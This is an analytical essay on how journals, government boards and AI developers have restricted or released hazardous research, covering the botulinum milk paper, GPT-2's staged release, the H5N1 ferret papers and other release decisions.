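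He also said that an author whose paper *Nature* rejected on security grounds could submit it to another journal whose editors didn't know about the rejection. *Nature* would normally tell only the author, although its editors could choose to alert an agency.

### The botulinum milk paper

The statement's main early test was the study by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University on botulinum toxin in the US milk supply. They calculated that a single attack could expose about 568,000 people. According to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*, Wein had discussed the work with federal officials and the dairy industry in the fall of 2004. He then sent the paper to an HHS official who had asked for it, heard nothing back, and assumed there was no problem.

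PNAS gave the paper the special security review that the 2003 signers had promised and scheduled it for publication in late May 2005. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at HHS, then asked the journal to withhold it, calling it a "road map for terrorists". The Academy delayed publication and met government officials. On 28 June it posted the paper online without substantive changes, as Check reported in *Bioterror paper gets online* (2005).

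Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president at the time, defended the decision in a signed editorial. He could find nothing important to a terrorist that was not already on the Web. He also thought a public warning might persuade more companies to follow food-protection guidelines, many of which were voluntary. The dispute lasted about a month, compared with nine months for the H5N1 papers. Readers could compare Alberts's reasons with the paper. Wein thought the journal had been right to pause and listen.

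The episode gives less support to the claim that whoever holds a result is best informed about its risks. PNAS could judge the paper's mathematics, but the government and the dairy companies knew more about milk and its pasteurization. During the talks, the Academy learned that the industry had improved pasteurization since 2001, so the country might be safer than the paper estimated. Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association added, in the Institute of Medicine's *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006), that Wein had relied on tests with canned vegetables and soup. Studies using milk had found that pasteurization destroyed far more of the toxin, but those studies were not public.

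HHS also disputed that the publisher would answer for its choice. A spokesman said that if an attack came, it would be "HHS, and not the Academy, that will have to deal with it". Other people would have to treat the patients, although an editor who made a mistake might lose a reputation or a job.

Detlefsen wanted an outside system to vet such papers and prohibit their publication where necessary. But his industry had its own interest in secrecy, and one harm of disclosure he cited was that frightened customers would stop buying milk. Elisa Harris, a security analyst at the University of Maryland, drew a more modest lesson, telling Check that the 2003 statement was "not sufficient" and that journals and scientists needed real guidelines.

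### OpenAI's founding pledge and GPT-2

AI developers began with a stronger promise of openness and even fewer rules for departing from it. When OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish what they did, in forms ranging from papers to code, and that it would share any patents with the world. This did not commit OpenAI to publishing everything, but readers could reasonably expect openness to be the norm.

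The founders privately expected that norm to expire. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote to co-chair Elon Musk in 2016 that it would "make sense to start being less open" as the organization got closer to building AI, and Musk replied, "Yup". OpenAI later published the exchange during a dispute with Musk. In the fuller text quoted by VentureBeat, Sutskever added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Scientists who joined because of the public pledge could not have known about that condition.

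OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". The charter did not specify a capability or test that would trigger the change, or mention competition as a reason to publish less.

OpenAI relied on this warning on 14 February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the feared uses: misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months. It knew that others could reproduce the model and hoped mainly to limit how many did so at first. Several outsiders commented on a draft of the announcement, but OpenAI made the decision.

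*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's technical report, covers the staged release that followed.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Fear of misuse; no evidence yet of actual harm |
| May | 355 million | Many other groups could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2 |
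| 5 November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse |

The August evidence supported caution. OpenAI reported that in one test, 72 percent of a group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected some of GPT-2's samples. OpenAI planned to release the full model within months unless its research partners or misuse of the August version gave it a reason to stop.

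Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the final release to 5 November. By then, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no one doing it, though it conceded that it could not know about every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown, using four ideologies, that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, which the company considered too little to rely on alone.

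OpenAI decided to release the full model partly because of a survey at Cornell University. People gave the model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. OpenAI treated the small increase over the August version as a reason to release, but it had made that version public itself. A developer reasoning this way could, after many small increases, release a model it would have refused to release at the start.

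OpenAI handled GPT-2 fairly well as an exception to an openness pledge. It gave its reasons for restricting the model, set a date to reconsider them, published what it learned and lifted the restriction. But OpenAI controlled the whole process, and outside control is the part of legitimate change that is hardest to provide under self-governance.

Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's attempt to release GPT-2 gradually but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, answered that the field would need precedents for handling high-stakes research and had to start setting them. In *Our principles* (April 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the concern about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" but credited it with teaching the company to release its technology step by step.

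### OpenAI from GPT-4 to open weights

OpenAI did not return to its old norm after GPT-2. It gave researchers and developers access to GPT-3 through an online platform but kept the weights private. With GPT-4, it stopped describing how it had built the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". In an interview the month the report came out, Sutskever said that competition was still the more important reason and that safety would matter more later.

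In its charter, OpenAI had told readers to expect less publishing for safety reasons, but not that it would withhold its methods to stay ahead of rivals. The competitive reason therefore amounted to a new release norm. OpenAI did state that reason openly, which is more than many companies do. It also planned to show further details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against scientific openness. But OpenAI would choose those advisers, and it set no date for reconsidering.

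OpenAI then moved back toward openness. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In July he postponed the release of the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 to allow more safety tests. OpenAI released the models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August.

For those tests, OpenAI's researchers acted as attackers and trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They concluded that the model still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. This was a better basis for a decision than the company had in February 2019, because it had published the threshold beforehand and its researchers examined what users might do to the weights after downloading them. OpenAI still ran the tests and judged the results itself.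 It also kept its most capable models closed, so the release changed its norm for only one class of model.

### Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Meta made the most prominent commercial case for open weights. In a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "Meta is committed to open source AI". He argued that open models were safer because more people could scrutinize them, and that Meta could afford to release them because, unlike its closed rivals, it did not make its money by selling access to models. But he had told an interviewer that April that Meta would not release a model if its capabilities changed so much that openness became irresponsible.

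In February 2025 Meta published a framework that would keep it from releasing models posing a high risk of severe cyber, chemical or biological harm. Zuckerberg's tone changed in July, when he wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta launched its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without open weights and said it hoped to open later versions. The 2024 letter's case for openness had rested partly on Meta's business model, so outsiders had reason to expect the policy to change if the business did.

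Google said in 2019 that it generally shared research after reviewing the potential for abuse. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, had since tightened internal vetting and begun holding "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that managers were most reluctant to share discoveries that competitors could exploit, or results that made Google's Gemini models look bad. The six-month limit at least sets an end to each delay. But the public learned of the policy from a newspaper, and the commercial reasons the researchers described were not in the 2019 statement.

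Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, never promised open weights. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it explained that it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It normally offers the public paid access to its models. In April 2026, it withheld public access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability, and gave the model only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software.

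Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much the ability to find them had improved in practice. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Anthropic had replaced the earlier restriction, which lasted about two months, with narrower safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

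| Change | Who decided | Reasons given | Trigger stated beforehand? | Restriction later lifted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI | Misuse | General warning in the charter, no threshold | Yes, in stages over nine months |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-4's methods, 2023 | OpenAI | Competition and safety | Warning covered safety and security only | Not known |
| OpenAI releases open weights, 2025 | OpenAI | A better open-source strategy; tests below its risk threshold | Yes, a published risk threshold | The release relaxed its practice for these models |
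| Meta becomes selective, 2025–2026 | Meta, led by Zuckerberg | New safety concerns | Yes, for severe risks | Not known; Meta hoped to open later versions |
| Google DeepMind delays papers, 2025 | Google DeepMind | Competition, by researchers' accounts | Only a general review for abuse | After six months for each paper |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic | Hacking ability | None known | Partly, after two months, through a similar model |

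In all six cases the developer made the final decision, and none gave an outside body a veto. Developers later publicly lifted or narrowed only the two restrictions based on a specific danger, those on GPT-2 and Mythos Preview. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a developer can more easily tell when to lift a restriction if it has named the harm it fears. A restriction made for competitive reasons has no comparable end point, because there will usually be another rival.

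### The unilateralist's curse

Even sincere and careful holders can produce a bad outcome when several of them have the same result. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Suppose five laboratories discover a method whose release would do more harm than good. Each decides alone, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly releasing it. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or about 59 percent. The chance that at least one releases the method is therefore

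1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or 41 percent.

If each laboratory has a 10 percent chance of misjudging a hazardous result as safe and publishing it, the chance that at least one of ten equally careful laboratories will do so is about 65 percent, assuming they decide independently. The laboratory that most underestimates the danger decides for everyone, because the others can't withhold a result it has already published.

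By the same arithmetic, if each of the five has a 10 percent chance of wrongly withholding a beneficial result, the chance that they all withhold it is 1 in 100,000. Separate decisions therefore work well for getting useful work published but poorly for keeping dangerous work private.

One remedy is for the holders to vote and follow the majority. A wrongful release would then require at least three of the five to make the same mistake, which lowers its chance to below 1 percent. This requires holders to know about one another and talk, which *Nature*'s practice of keeping rejections confidential made difficult. It also works only if their errors are independent. Laboratories that read the same papers and hire from the same universities may share a blind spot, and if all five always erred together, the risk would be 10 percent with or without a vote.

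A result often has more individual holders than institutional ones, and any employee or partner with a copy can decide for everyone else by releasing it. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days into the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

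Developers who favor release draw a different conclusion from these numbers. If one of the five laboratories decides never to publish, there is still a 34 percent chance that at least one of the other four will release the method. The cautious laboratory has given up credit and perhaps revenue to reduce the risk from 41 percent to 34. These developers reason that restraint by a single developer mostly hurts that developer and does little to protect the public, so it might as well release the result with good documentation and safeguards.

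The case of GPT-2 partly supports this reply. More than five groups had replicated the model by August 2019, and others released larger language models before OpenAI finished its staged release. But the other holders had not decided independently, and Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, described how OpenAI's example influenced them. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute held back the large version of their model, Grover, partly because of OpenAI's argument. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a version comparable in size to those already public. Connor Leahy, who had reproduced the full GPT-2 on his own, planned to publish it but decided against it to help establish responsible norms. Crootof had commented on a draft of OpenAI's announcement, but the developers' choices support the account.

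A laboratory's public restraint can reduce risk more by influencing other laboratories than by withholding its own model. If it cut the other four laboratories' chance of a wrongful release from 10 to 5 percent each, the total risk would fall to about 19 percent. This influence is limited because any one holder can still release the model, as two students at Brown University did when they published their copy.

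Developers can also weaken each other's restraint. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to let it adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company promised to acknowledge any such adjustment publicly. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, told Fortune (2025) that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the company was signaling that none of its safety statements were "carved in stone". OpenAI can answer that a safeguard does little good once an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere. But if every developer adopted the same clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

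### Checks inside and outside the company

Developers have set up internal bodies to make their decisions less arbitrary. OpenAI (2025) described a Safety Advisory Group, drawn from several teams, that assesses risks and advises the company's leadership. A committee of the board can delay a major release until its safety concerns are resolved. After OpenAI's restructuring, that committee belongs to the nonprofit and owes its duty solely to the mission, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring. The group doubts how much power the committee has in practice, writing that it "supposedly" amounts to a right to approve the company's actions. A committee that can say no to the chief executive is an improvement on an executive deciding alone, but it is still part of the institution whose models it reviews.

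*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed taking part of the decision away from the developer. A neutral "staged release board" would choose which people and organizations received early access to a model, so auditors would not have to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. The developer might still decide when to release the model, but it could no longer pick only friendly examiners.

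Crootof left open whether researchers, their institution, an independent board or a government should weigh the risks, and thought different harms might need different bodies. She acknowledged that a company could exaggerate a danger to excuse self-serving secrecy. She proposed that developers disclose what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can publicly challenge weak reasons. Such criticism does little harm to a company that has no close competitor or whose customers do not care.

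The wider record of voluntary restraint in AI is modest. Toby Shevlane's dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, is based on 42 interviews conducted between 2019 and 2021 and covers GPT-2, the platform for GPT-3 and new ethics rules at AI conferences. He found minor successes but slow progress overall, and resistance from researchers and from the institutions that reformers were trying to change. Scientists expected authors to share their software promptly, and no single laboratory could change that expectation for the field.

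In his 2026 principles, Altman promised that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change. As an example, he wrote that the company might someday have to give users less freedom in order to make society more resilient. This is more specific than the warning in the 2018 charter, and outsiders can hold the company to its promise to explain changes. Altman did not say what evidence would justify the tradeoff, or who besides OpenAI would examine that evidence.

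## Did evidence or procedure change the board's mind in 2012?

Whether an outside board would decide better than a developer depends partly on how easily the people who convene it can steer it. The NSABB's reversal on the H5N1 papers offers a test. In November 2011, its members unanimously opposed full publication. In March 2012, they backed publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6.

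Supporters of expert boards can say the members changed their advice because they received better information. Skeptics can point out that NIH had funded both studies, managed the board and planned the second meeting, and that the new advice got the government out of an embarrassing dispute.

### What changed between the two reviews

| | Autumn 2011 | March 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts | The originals | Revised versions, with clarifications and some added data |
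| Field data | Published data | Unpublished findings on how H5N1 was spreading and evolving in nature |
| Intelligence | No briefing known | A classified briefing |
| Speakers | Members conferred by phone and email | Both authors, a scientist who worked with them, and outside officials and experts |
| Federal policy | No general rule on misuse | A new policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC), issued as the board met |
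| Choices | Publish in full, redact, or withhold | In practice, publish in full or withhold |

Fouchier said his revision made clear that the airborne virus had not killed ferrets, and that *Science* had given him more room to discuss the benefits. According to CIDRAP News, Kawaoka thought that explaining what his findings meant for public health had played a key role. Keim listed the new policy among the things the board took into account, although it could not make either manuscript less dangerous. The policy may have reassured members that someone would examine the next such experiment earlier.

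The government's written instructions left open the possibility of redaction by asking whether the board thought the information should be communicated "and if so, to what extent". But at the meeting Francis Collins, NIH's director, told members that nobody could quickly build a system for giving the details to selected people. According to Scientific American, the board came to see that redaction was effectively no longer an option.

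### How the majority and the minority read the same paper

In its first statement after the vote, the NSABB (2012) supported unrestricted communication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a "significant and immediate risk" to public health and safety. The fuller findings that followed changed "immediate" to "near-term" and also allowed restriction when a risk was so great that no possible benefit could justify it. Both changes came after the members had voted and made the rule slightly stricter.

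The majority gave three main reasons for publishing, according to the NSABB's findings:

- The data were "not immediately enabling". The altered viruses did not appear to be both highly pathogenic and able to spread between ferrets through the air, so the papers did not seem to make misuse possible in the near term.
- The new field data suggested that knowing the mutations could help countries watch for dangerous strains, judge the risk from those in circulation and choose vaccines to stockpile. The majority conceded that scientists still had to validate these ideas.
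- Other countries might think the United States was holding back information that could protect them, which could damage the cooperation that pandemic planning depends on.

The first of these contradicted the board's view in autumn 2011 that the details would let others make an H5N1 strain that spread between mammals.

The six dissenters still considered the data in Fouchier's paper "immediately and directly enabling". In their reading, his viruses spread through the air and appeared as pathogenic as the natural strain he started with. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because he had used less virulent strains. They also expected less benefit from publication, because viruses in nature might evolve differently and looking for the laboratory's mutations could distract from more important ones. Existing monitoring, in their view, was also too weak to catch a highly transmissible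 strain before it spread.

Much of this disagreement was about the only seven ferrets that had caught Fouchier's virus through the air. He reported no severe disease in any of them. Thomas Inglesby, who directed the Center for Biosecurity at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and was not on the board, found this unconvincing. He testified in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Biological Security* (2012) that natural H5N1 and the altered virus both killed ferrets when placed directly into the windpipe. He had seen no public evidence that the altered virus would be milder than natural H5N1 in people.

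Keim acknowledged at the same hearing that the small number of ferrets made some of the data "less than definitive". If the virus killed 35 percent of the ferrets it infected through the air, all seven would survive about 5 percent of the time (0.65 to the seventh power). If it killed 25 percent, all seven would survive about 13 percent of the time. Their survival is therefore evidence against a virus that kills nearly every ferret it infects this way, but it does not rule out one that kills a quarter of them. With so few animals, careful readers could reasonably disagree about the paper.

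### Osterholm's letter

On 12 April Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, sent a letter to Amy Patterson, the NIH official through whom the board reports to the government. He copied it to the other members, and within a day someone leaked it to *Science* and *Nature*. He wrote that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". According to MDedge's *Controversy Over H5N1 Flu Continues*, he thought officials had looked more for a way "to get us out of this difficult situation" than for a sound weighing of risks and benefits, though he was not suggesting a "sinister motive".

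Osterholm's most specific complaint was about conflicts of interest. The experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the work did the same kind of research, so the decision would affect their own laboratories. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), from the center Osterholm directs, summarizes his other objections. Nobody who monitored H5N1 in the field had addressed the claim that the data would help surveillance, and nobody had presented data on whether the findings would help develop vaccines. He called the security briefing one of the most "incomplete" and "useless" he had ever heard, partly because it left out the danger that irresponsible researchers would repeat the experiments without proper precautions.

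Osterholm also reported that Fouchier had told the board about another result that was not in the manuscript. Osterholm expected it to raise the same questions when Fouchier tried to publish it, and he complained that the board had "kicked the can down the road".

Two other dissenters partly supported him. Susan Ehrlich, the retired judge, told *Science*'s news service that the letter made "very valid points". David Relman thought the process had been unbalanced and had left him too little time to assess new data that no outside scientist had yet reviewed. The first review had been much longer, and Osterholm told New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) that calling it in-depth "would not do it justice".

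### The reply from NIH and from the board's chair

Patterson answered on 25 April. NIH at first refused to give her letter to journalists, then released it on 4 May after sharing it with Congress, according to 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (2012). She wrote that NIH had been very interested in the board's advice but there was "no 'right answer'" toward which it tried to steer the members. She also denied that NIH had asked the board to reconsider its earlier advice, saying the board's task was to judge the revised manuscripts, not the originals.

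CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) sets out her replies to his particular complaints.

| Osterholm's complaint | Patterson's reply |
|---|---|
| The agenda favored publication | NIH sent members a draft on 21 March, and its staff found no comment on it from him |
| NIH left out senior flu researchers he had tried to have heard | NIH received no names from him |
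| No disinterested expert reviewed how easily others could repeat the work | The board's members were themselves impartial experts, and they discussed the question at length |
| Nobody with field experience spoke about surveillance | A US Department of Agriculture official and a senior World Health Organization (WHO) official attended |
| The security briefing was useless | Many members called it "thorough and helpful" |

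She added that Osterholm had presented some of the supposedly missing views himself. That weakens the charge that NIH kept the board from hearing the other side, though a board member is a poor substitute for an independent witness.

Osterholm and Patterson contradict each other about the invitations. In the part of his letter reproduced in Pandemic Information News' *Osterholm's Letter to the National Institute of Health* (2012), Osterholm wrote that he had "personally tried" to have the flu researchers represented. He may have asked someone other than Patterson's staff, or he or Patterson may have misremembered.

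Keim, the acting chair, accepted more of the criticism than NIH did. He told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the witness list had been biased. The main speakers were the two authors, who wanted to publish in prestigious journals, and a collaborator of both groups who also wanted to publish. Keim did not think this had distorted the result, because scientists question one another's data as part of their work and the members had time to ask Fouchier hard questions. He regarded the meeting as fact-finding, not a debate between two sides.

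That is a fair defense of how the board handled the virology, but Keim did not apply it to the intelligence briefing. Representatives of the National Intelligence Council and the National Counterterrorism Center told members that publishing the papers would add little to the risk of misuse, while withholding them would probably have serious political consequences. The briefing was classified "secret", and the supporting evidence was classified at a higher level. Keim said the members, most of them academics, "pretty much had to take this assessment on faith", and he thought it had "a great effect" on their decisions.

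Fauci told the senators that he disagreed with Osterholm about the briefing because he trusted the director of national intelligence to tell the board what it needed to know. According to Maher in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, Osterholm had worked on biosecurity for the health department for 20 years, so he had more experience than most members for judging the briefing. Neither man could discuss its contents in public. The briefing gave most of the board new evidence that they could not check, and part of it concerned diplomacy, not the danger of the papers.

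### Did Fouchier change his account?

Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, raised a different doubt about the new evidence. In *Science versus Spin* (2012), he compared Fouchier's public statements before and after publication came under threat.

| Date | What Fouchier said, or reporters wrote after hearing him |
|---|---|
| September 2011 | The virus spread between ferrets as efficiently as seasonal flu; *New Scientist* reported that it killed those that caught it through the air |
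| November 2011 | It was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make" |
| January 2012 | ABC News reported, after a tour with Fouchier, that all 40 ferrets in the experiment had died |
| 29 February 2012 | It seemed to spread poorly, and it caused no severe disease in ferrets that caught it through the air |

Sandman suspected that Fouchier had exaggerated his results to attract attention and played them down once that attention threatened publication, though Sandman acknowledged that he was inferring the motive. He also found that neither Fouchier nor his employer had publicly corrected the early reports, and that the employer had claimed on its website for months that the virus "spreads more easily among humans than previously thought", although nobody had tested it on humans.

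Fouchier denied that his account had changed. Asked about the contradiction in a podcast interview on 26 March, he said many press quotations were "simply wrong". He said he had reported in Malta, and in the original manuscript, that ferrets infected through the air got sick but did not die. The interviewer, virologist Vincent Racaniello, had earlier suggested that Fouchier's February remarks might concern different experiments, according to CIDRAP News' *Details of H5N1 study spark queries from congressman, experts*.

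Michael Imperiale, a board member who had read the original manuscript, told *Science*'s news service that Fouchier's new account was "not what was in the paper". He said the paper had led the board to believe that airborne infection was also lethal. Imperiale favored publishing both papers, so he had no obvious reason to make Fouchier look bad. His remark does not establish that Fouchier misled anyone, because a badly written manuscript could have left the same impression.

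The clarification may also have mattered less to the vote than the public discussion suggested. Seven board members commented on it in early March, and by Sandman's account nearly all were as worried as before. They had objected mainly because Fouchier had reported making a dangerous virus spread through the air between mammals, and he had not withdrawn that claim.

### Testing both explanations against the votes

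The two votes suggest that NIH did not simply push the board toward publication. The members considered both papers at one meeting, with the same speakers, the same intelligence briefing and the same option unavailable, yet they agreed on Kawaoka's paper and split on the other. Keim attributed the difference to Kawaoka's use of a less dangerous flu virus. The six dissenters also voted openly against an outcome they could see the officials in the room would welcome.

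But the scientific difference between the papers does not explain why the board changed its advice on Kawaoka's. He had used the milder virus from the start, yet in November the members still opposed publishing his paper in full. New field data, a better account of the benefits, and the intelligence briefing may each have helped persuade them.

The loss of redaction as an option could have produced both March votes even if no member had changed their mind about the danger. Suppose every member thought redaction was best for both papers. In November they could recommend it, but in March they had to choose between publication and suppression. Almost anyone would choose publication for a fairly mild virus, which would make that vote unanimous. They might well divide over the more dangerous one, which would produce a split vote.

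This explanation is incomplete. The November vote for redaction was split, so not every member ranked the options that way, and the twelve members in the March majority said they had changed their view of what the data would enable. But several members later gave the missing option some weight. Keim and others told *Nature* that they would still have preferred to publish with controlled access. Ken Berns, a molecular geneticist on the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that "they couldn't make redaction work". All 18 members agreed on the critical need for a system of controlled access.

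Redaction of Fouchier's paper would have won 10 to 8 if four of the twelve members in the majority had chosen it and the six dissenters had joined them. Nobody has shown that four would have done so. Keim declined to reveal his own vote, and some of those who told *Nature* they preferred controlled access may have been dissenters.

NIH need not have acted in bad faith. WHO's group in Geneva had also concluded that redaction would not work, and Collins may have described the obstacles to the board accurately. But the board's 2007 framework allowed reviewers to recommend waiting until a stated condition made publication safer, so the board could have asked *Science* to hold Fouchier's paper until a controlled-access system existed or officials had formally given up on one. Patterson wrote in her April letter that the government was still trying to develop such a system. The board's findings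 list only two votes, neither on delay.

The most plausible explanation is that evidence and procedure both mattered, at different points. The members treated the papers differently because of what they knew about the two viruses. The narrower choice probably did more than any new fact about Kawaoka's virus to move his paper from redaction to full publication. The intelligence briefing may have decided the vote on Fouchier's paper for some of the twelve, though outsiders are least able to judge that part.

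### Records that would settle the question

Several records could resolve the remaining disputes, though most are confidential or may not survive:

- **The original manuscripts.** Anyone who could compare them with the revised versions would see whether Fouchier's account of the ferrets had changed. Sandman complained that outsiders would never have the chance.
- **Emails about the agenda.** Osterholm's messages to NIH before the meeting would show whether he had proposed speakers and to whom.
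- **The intelligence assessment.** Even a declassified summary would show whether the analysts had considered careless researchers as well as terrorists, and how much of their advice concerned diplomacy.
- **Notes of the closed session.** These would show when Collins spoke about redaction, whether members challenged him and whether anyone proposed a delay. Congressman Jim Sensenbrenner wrote to NIH and the White House asking how officials had reached their decisions, so their replies might help too.

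The most useful evidence would be each member's ranking of full publication, redaction and suppression for each paper, before and after the briefings. No public record of such rankings exists, but the members could still describe their preferences from memory without disclosing anything classified.

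## Can a hazardous result be shared with some and withheld from others?

Redaction stopped being an option for the H5N1 papers in March 2012 because no system existed for giving the redacted methods only to the people who needed them. If one had existed, *Science* and *Nature* could have narrowed their openness pledge without breaking it. Selective sharing has sometimes worked in biology and cryptography, but usually with few recipients and a short delay. The flu papers had potential recipients all over the world, and nobody could say when the secrecy would end.

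### Why controlled access failed for H5N1

The NSABB's 2007 framework listed restricted distribution as an option for reviewers. Four years later, when the board first recommended it, no organization had the job of deciding who should receive a restricted paper. NIH knew the scientists it funded, but it could not judge whether a laboratory in Hanoi or Cairo would keep a document safe, and foreign governments might have resented an American agency for trying. WHO had better standing abroad, but it could not bind recipients to secrecy or punish a leak.

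American law also made it hard for the government to share unclassified research with only selected people. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone may request a document that a federal agency holds, and the agency must release it unless an exemption applies. Classified documents are exempt, but the government had not classified these papers. If NIH had stored the full manuscripts and passed them to approved recipients, a newspaper could have requested copies, and NIH might have had no legal ground to refuse.

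Export law created a different problem. US rules exempt research that its authors intend to publish openly. Once the authors agreed to withhold their methods, that part of the work could lose the exemption, and anyone sending it to a foreign laboratory, even in ordinary scientific correspondence, might need a licence. The rules can also apply to showing a document to a foreign colleague inside the United States.

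The countries that had supplied the viruses also had a claim to the results. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples to WHO's laboratories, complaining that companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Governments negotiated the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework largely to resolve that dispute. Under the framework, laboratories should share genetic sequence data promptly with the laboratory that provided a sample. Lawyers could have argued over whether this covered mutations made in Rotterdam, but an Indonesian health minister would probably not have cared about the legal question if the US government were deciding whether Indonesia could read research on a virus that came from there.

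Even with all this settled, a long list of recipients would have made a leak likely. Suppose each recipient has a 1 percent chance of leaking the document in a given year, independently of the others. With eight recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 8 percent. With 100 recipients it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 percent.

By February 2012, restricting the papers would gain little because many flu researchers had already seen them, Richard Ebright told Butler in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. Ebright, one of the sharpest critics of the experiments, thought it much more urgent to impose strict rules on the laboratories doing such work.

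These obstacles could have been removed. Congress could have added an exemption to the information law, and governments could have agreed on a list of trusted laboratories. But these changes would have taken years, and the journals were already holding two finished papers.

### The botulinum toxin report of 2013

A year after the flu papers appeared, another group managed to withhold the dangerous part of a result and release it later. In October 2013, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that bacteria from a baby with botulism made a toxin unlike the seven known types. They called it type H, and in their tests the available antitoxins gave poor protection against it.

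Botulinum toxin is among the most poisonous substances known, and someone with the gene sequence for a newly discovered type might have tried to produce it in another microbe. After consulting federal agencies, the authors and the journal published the discovery but withheld the sequence, which scientists would normally deposit in a public database. They meant to release the sequence once there was an effective treatment.

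Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then found that the toxin was a hybrid of types A and F and that existing antitoxin against type A neutralized it. That removed the reason for secrecy. The sequence became public in late 2014, a little over a year after the first report, and the CDC team published its full results in 2015.

This was an easier case than H5N1. The hazardous detail was a single genetic sequence, and the paper would still be useful without it. Doctors could look out for the new toxin without knowing the sequence. The scientists best placed to test antitoxins worked mostly in US laboratories that already needed federal registration and security checks to handle the bacterium, so nobody had to create a vetting system.

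The outcome also shows why a hazardous result should reach somebody outside the group that found it. Other laboratories established that the danger was smaller than the first report suggested. If the California group had kept the bacterium and the sequence entirely to itself, the secrecy might have continued long after it stopped being justified.

### Voluntary review of cryptography papers in 1981

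Cryptographers had tried selective sharing a generation earlier, with a single recipient. Encryption had mostly been the business of governments until university researchers began publishing methods in the late 1970s. Bobby Ray Inman, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), feared that the papers would help other countries protect their own messages or find weaknesses in American codes. Both risks concerned the NSA because it breaks foreign codes and protects US government communications.

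At the agency's urging, the American Council on Education, a university association, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its members came mainly from universities and from mathematical and computing societies, and the NSA's general counsel also took part. In February 1981 the group proposed that authors send relevant papers to the NSA before publication, on these terms:

- The NSA would tell researchers as precisely as it could which subjects worried it.
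- It would review manuscripts promptly and, as far as secrecy allowed, explain any change, deletion or delay it requested.
- An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five. The NSA's director would name two of its members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from candidates put forward by the National Academy of Sciences.
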